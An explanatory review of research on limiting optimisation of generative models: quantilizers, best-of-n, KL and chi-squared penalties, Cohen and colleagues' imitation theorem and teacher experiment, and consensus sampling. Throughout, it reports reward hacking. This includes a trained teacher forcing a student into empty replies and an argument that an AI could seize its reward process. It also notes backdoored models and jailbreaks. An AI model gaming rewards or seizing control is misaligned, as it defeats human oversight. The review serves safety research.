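### Best-of-n sampling and the price of power

*Best-of-n sampling* draws n outputs from a model and returns the one with the highest reward. An output can be returned only if it is drawn, so its probability of being returned is at most n times its base probability. Best-of-100 therefore has the same bound, and so the same worst-case risk, as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Its output ranks slightly lower by reward, on average at the 99.0th percentile of the base distribution, compared with the 99.5th for the quantilizer.

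In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base distribution to the extent that it is more powerful. A single sample from a model of good, capable people is about as safe as such a person, and about as unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry. Taking the best of many samples finds better plans, but the base distribution rarely produces these plans, and there is less reason to trust them. A plan that reads like a brilliant biologist's might come from the model imitating a deceptive AI that is posing as a biologist.

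The arithmetic supports Jermyn. If one human plan in a million solves a problem, a system needs about a million samples to find it, and the bound on the chance of a one-in-a-million disaster is then 100%. Quality also improves more slowly as the number of samples grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses a case in which quality follows a normal distribution. Even with a perfect judge, best-of-n then improves on the average output by at most √(2 log n) standard deviations. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raises this limit only from 3.0 to 4.3, but it raises the bound on harm a hundredfold.

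One reply is that quantilizers were meant to be safer than other optimisers, not safer than generative models, and only on tasks where the base distribution is safe and a little filtering is enough. If one plan in 100 is good and one in a billion is disastrous, sampling from the best 1% (q = 0.01) keeps the risk to at most one in 10 million. Another reply proposes retraining the model on its own better outputs, so that its typical performance gradually improves. Jermyn answers that a gradual path could still lead from typical human behaviour to a dangerous system. The bounds on harm also multiply with each round, so keeping the better half ten times permits about the same increase in harm as keeping the best thousandth once.

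*Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that lowering q will seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly, and that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers. MIRI's answer to a similar worry is that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to an unrestricted optimiser if doing so would be very unusual under the base distribution, so this defence also depends on how good that distribution is.

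### What different limits permit

A quantilizer limits the ratio of each action's new probability to its base probability. Post-training usually penalises the KL divergence instead, which is the average of the logarithm of that ratio. The *chi-squared divergence* is the average of the ratio itself, minus one.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 just satisfies each limit in the table. The right-hand column shows how likely a disaster with a base probability of one in a million could become under another system that satisfies the same limit.

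| Limit | Highest possible probability of the disaster |
|---|---|
| No action more than 100 times as probable as under the base | 0.01% |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 99 | 1% |
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats | 38% |
| Total variation distance of at most 0.99 | 99% |

Even if the base model is a perfect model of people, a KL limit can permit far more than a quantilizer would. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) cites a proof by Huang and colleagues that chi-squared penalties give guarantees that KL penalties can't.

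Whether a trained system comes near the worst case depends on the errors in its reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that KL penalties can fail completely if those errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose the base produces some worthless output once in a trillion samples, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a million points. A system that produces it once in 1,000 samples and otherwise copies the base gains about 1,000 points on average, with a KL divergence from the base of only 0.02 nats. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the KL penalty can bring arbitrarily large real improvements. Kwa and colleagues measured reward models that looked light-tailed, which is reassuring for similar systems, but they warn that future sources of reward may be heavy-tailed.

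*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-n sampling with an imperfect reward also suffers from reward hacking when n is large, meaning that it picks outputs that score well without being good. The paper proposes a more pessimistic selection rule that doesn't get worse with more samples. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a "hacking threshold", beyond which stronger selection no longer increases the true reward.

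Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, cite an experiment in which 25% of the preference labels were noise and results got worse beyond 16 samples. Their remedy borrows from consensus decoding. It chooses the output with the highest value of

reward + β · average similarity to the other samples.

When β, the weight on the similarity term, is 0, the method is best-of-n, and when β is very large, it is MBR decoding. Intermediate values beat both in a wide range of settings, though another reward model judged the outputs. A KL term mostly failed to help, perhaps because it treats "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." as entirely different outputs. But the similarity term, like consensus decoding, protects only against unusual outputs.

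Tightening a limit also has drawbacks. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that staying close to a poor reference limits a system's performance, while a weaker penalty lets it exploit errors in the reward. In *ARMOR* (2026), a study of long training runs, penalising divergence from the base model made performance worsen quickly, so the researchers used the best model so far as the reference. A small divergence from such a reference shows little about how far the system has moved from what people would do. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) also notes that a KL penalty limits how much a system changes but not in which direction.

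### Close to the imitator, far from the people

Even a strict KL limit may protect the wrong thing if the base only imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, give a simple example with coins. Suppose the human coin never lands heads, while the base model's coin and the trained system's coin each land heads 0.1% of the time. Then

- KL(people‖base) is 0.001 nats, so the base looks like an excellent imitation;
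- KL(system‖base) is zero, so the system satisfies any limit;
- KL(system‖people) is infinite, because the system sometimes does something that people never do.

The result is the same however small the first figure is. Training a base model reduces KL(people‖base), and the post-training penalty limits KL(system‖base). Safety depends on KL(system‖people), which has no upper bound even when the other two are small.

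A reward for heads makes matters worse. If the system may diverge from the base by 2 nats, it can raise the frequency of heads from 0.1% to 39%, and with 6.9 nats it can always get heads. In general, a system needs log(1/p) nats to always do something that the base does with probability p. Base models give a little probability to text that nobody writes, so there is usually some such text that the system could make more frequent.

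### Why more data may not close the gap

Better training should shrink that leftover probability. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem says that in new situations it can stay large enough to exploit, even for an ideal learner. Their ideal learner uses *Solomonoff induction*, which considers every computer program that might be producing people's actions. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−length in bits), so shorter programs count for more. After each human action, the learner multiplies every program's weight by the probability that the program gave to that action. Its prediction is the weighted average over all programs. The proof then goes as follows:

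1. Take any program that predicts people, and any event E that has never happened.
2. Write a variant that copies the program until E happens and from then on pursues nearly the highest possible reward. This takes some number of extra bits, Δ, mainly to describe E and the reward.
3. Since E has never happened, the program and its variant have made identical predictions. No amount of data has changed their relative weights, so the variant still has at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight.
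4. The same is true of every program. When E happens, the learner therefore gives a total weight of at least 2^(−Δ) to the possibility that people will now pursue the reward.
5. A system that does so has a KL divergence from the learner of at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats.

If Δ is 20, the system's total divergence from the base model is at most 14 nats, whether it runs for an hour or ten years. Until E happens, the system can imitate the base model, which adds no divergence. The bound holds even though no person would ever have behaved this way.

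More training data helps only by including simple events that would otherwise be unprecedented, and new ones keep coming. For example, "the trillionth action" is a very short description of something that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

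The theorem shows that an AI can get high reward while staying close to the model's distribution, but not that its behaviour would be harmful. Cohen and colleagues argue separately that the surest way to keep a reward at its maximum may be to take control of the process that assigns it and stop people from interfering. If the reward captured what people want, the theorem would be good news. One component of Δ is hard to interpret because it describes a number that depends on the whole history so far.

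### The teacher who stopped talking

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a system to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, a base model that was close to the state of the art at the time, played the student and was also the model used as the reference for the KL limit. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive it sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the teacher's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

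The usual fixed penalty per token didn't work well. It either stopped the system from learning at all or failed to restrain it once it had found a high-reward strategy. The researchers therefore built a network that couldn't exceed a total budget of either 10 or 20 nats per episode.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and the classifier scored its empty replies as neutral (0.5). The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. With 10 nats, the teacher couldn't force the student into silence, but it used nearly all of them trying and had moderate success. Most of the nats were used in the first few replies, because once a transcript contains several empty turns, the base model gives a high probability to more of them, and continuing uses almost none.

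GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10 nats against base | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

With a budget of 10 nats, a system can always do something that the base model does only once in 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly stays silent after remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the system was further from people than from the base model, as in the coin example. But this is their judgment about the training data, and they did not measure it.

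When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversations but kept the total divergence budget the same, empty replies became more frequent with a budget of 20 nats and stayed about as frequent with 10. Lower divergence per token therefore didn't make the behaviour more normal, and the researchers advise developers to watch the total divergence.

The experiment is good evidence that a system can use a small budget to push a base model into a simple pattern that then sustains itself. But the reward was unusually easy to exploit, because it added up over replies and so favoured short ones. Cohen and colleagues concede that they haven't confirmed that behaviour is simple *because* it is nearly optimal, which is a step in their argument. They also concede that Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic algorithm, and that their base model and training were both too weak to test the theory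 directly.

Real imitators may also fail in the opposite way, by becoming too confident in new situations, where the theorem assumes they stay uncertain. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that neural networks trained to imitate experts on robot-control tasks became *more* confident away from the demonstrations. The spread of actions they predicted shrank towards zero. If the spread falls to a tenth, the part of the KL penalty for differing from the network's average action rises a hundredfold. The penalty then pulls the robot strongly towards an action that the demonstrations give no evidence for. This makes it harder to exploit leftover probability, but it doesn't keep the robot close to what the expert would do. The networks predicted bell curves over continuous movements, so the finding may not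 carry over to language models, which give every token some probability.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base with a more cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the human demonstrator and, instead of averaging over them, gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

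Suppose there are two plausible models of a travel agent:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book the first restaurant | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Book the second restaurant | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.445 | 0.40 |
| Cancel the client's trip | 0 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Ask the agent | – | – | – | 0.10 |

An optimiser with a KL budget could increase the 0.5% chance of cancelling under the average. It can't do this under the minimum, which gives cancelling zero probability, because any positive probability of cancelling would then make the divergence infinite.

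If the true model of the demonstrator is in the set, the minimum probability across the set is never higher than the true probability of any action. A lower base probability can only increase the divergence, so KL(system‖imitator) is at least KL(system‖people), and limiting KL(system‖imitator) also limits KL(system‖people). To keep the true model in the set, the imitator must retain models with very little weight. If the true model starts with a weight of one in a billion, keeping it in the set forever with 99% probability requires a cutoff of about one in 100 billion.

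The protection is strongest against things people never do. If people cause a disaster once in a million cases, a 2-nat limit still allows an AI to cause one with a probability of 18%, even when the limit is measured from the human distribution instead of the model's.

In a toy simulation of the travel agent, with about half a million candidate models, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. During most steps, though, no client needed anything. In general, the probability of asking goes to zero, because the sum of its cubes over all time is finite, but the total number of questions can still grow without limit. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t meets this condition and would lead to about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

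Nobody can yet build this imitator for language. It would have to keep track of every plausible model of human behaviour, while ordinary training produces a single network. A group of separately trained networks could approximate this set, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might leave out the one model that matters. They also acknowledge that staying close to human behaviour could limit a system's ability, and that someone has to be available to answer its questions.

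### Requiring several models to agree

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use a related idea without any model of people. They assume that at least s out of k models are safe, without knowing which ones. Each round of their algorithm picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It accepts the output with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it) / (average of all k probabilities).

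If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it declines to answer.

Suppose two of three models are safe. If the models give an output probabilities of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, the algorithm accepts it 90% of the time. If the third model is malicious and gives a harmful output a probability of 0.5, but the safe models each give it 0.001, the algorithm accepts it only 0.6% of the time. The chance of drawing and accepting an output in one round equals the average of its s lowest probabilities (here, s is 2), which can't exceed the average for the safe models. Over R rounds, the risk is therefore at most R times the average risk of the safest s models. This holds for any definition of harm, including harms nobody can detect by reading the output, such as a hidden message.

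However, the algorithm may refuse to answer. How often it refuses depends on how much the safe models overlap, which for two models is one minus the total variation distance between them. With an overlap of 0.2, the chance of no answer after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. Reducing this chance to 1% takes up to 44 rounds, which also raises the bound on risk to 44 times the safe models' risk.

The overlap may be close to zero for long texts, as it was between a single model's widest and narrowest sampler settings. At an overlap of 0.002, getting the same 1% could take about 4,600 rounds. Kalai and colleagues call small overlap a crucial limitation and expect the method to work better for constrained outputs such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas.

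One test of consensus sampling used three image sources, one of which hid a fictitious credit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would have returned such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none for 30 prompts, and with four rounds it always gave an answer. With so few prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%. The test was also easy, because the two safe sources were the same model and so overlapped completely.

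Consensus sampling can't remove a fault that the supposedly safe models share. Some jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training) work on many models, so Kalai and colleagues expect consensus sampling to work better against a backdoor planted in one model than against jailbreaks.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the algorithm so that it refuses less often. When no output passes, the modified algorithm has a 50% chance of returning one of the rejected outputs that came closest to passing. The original bound doesn't cover these outputs. If the safe models barely overlap, one of these outputs could come from the malicious model.
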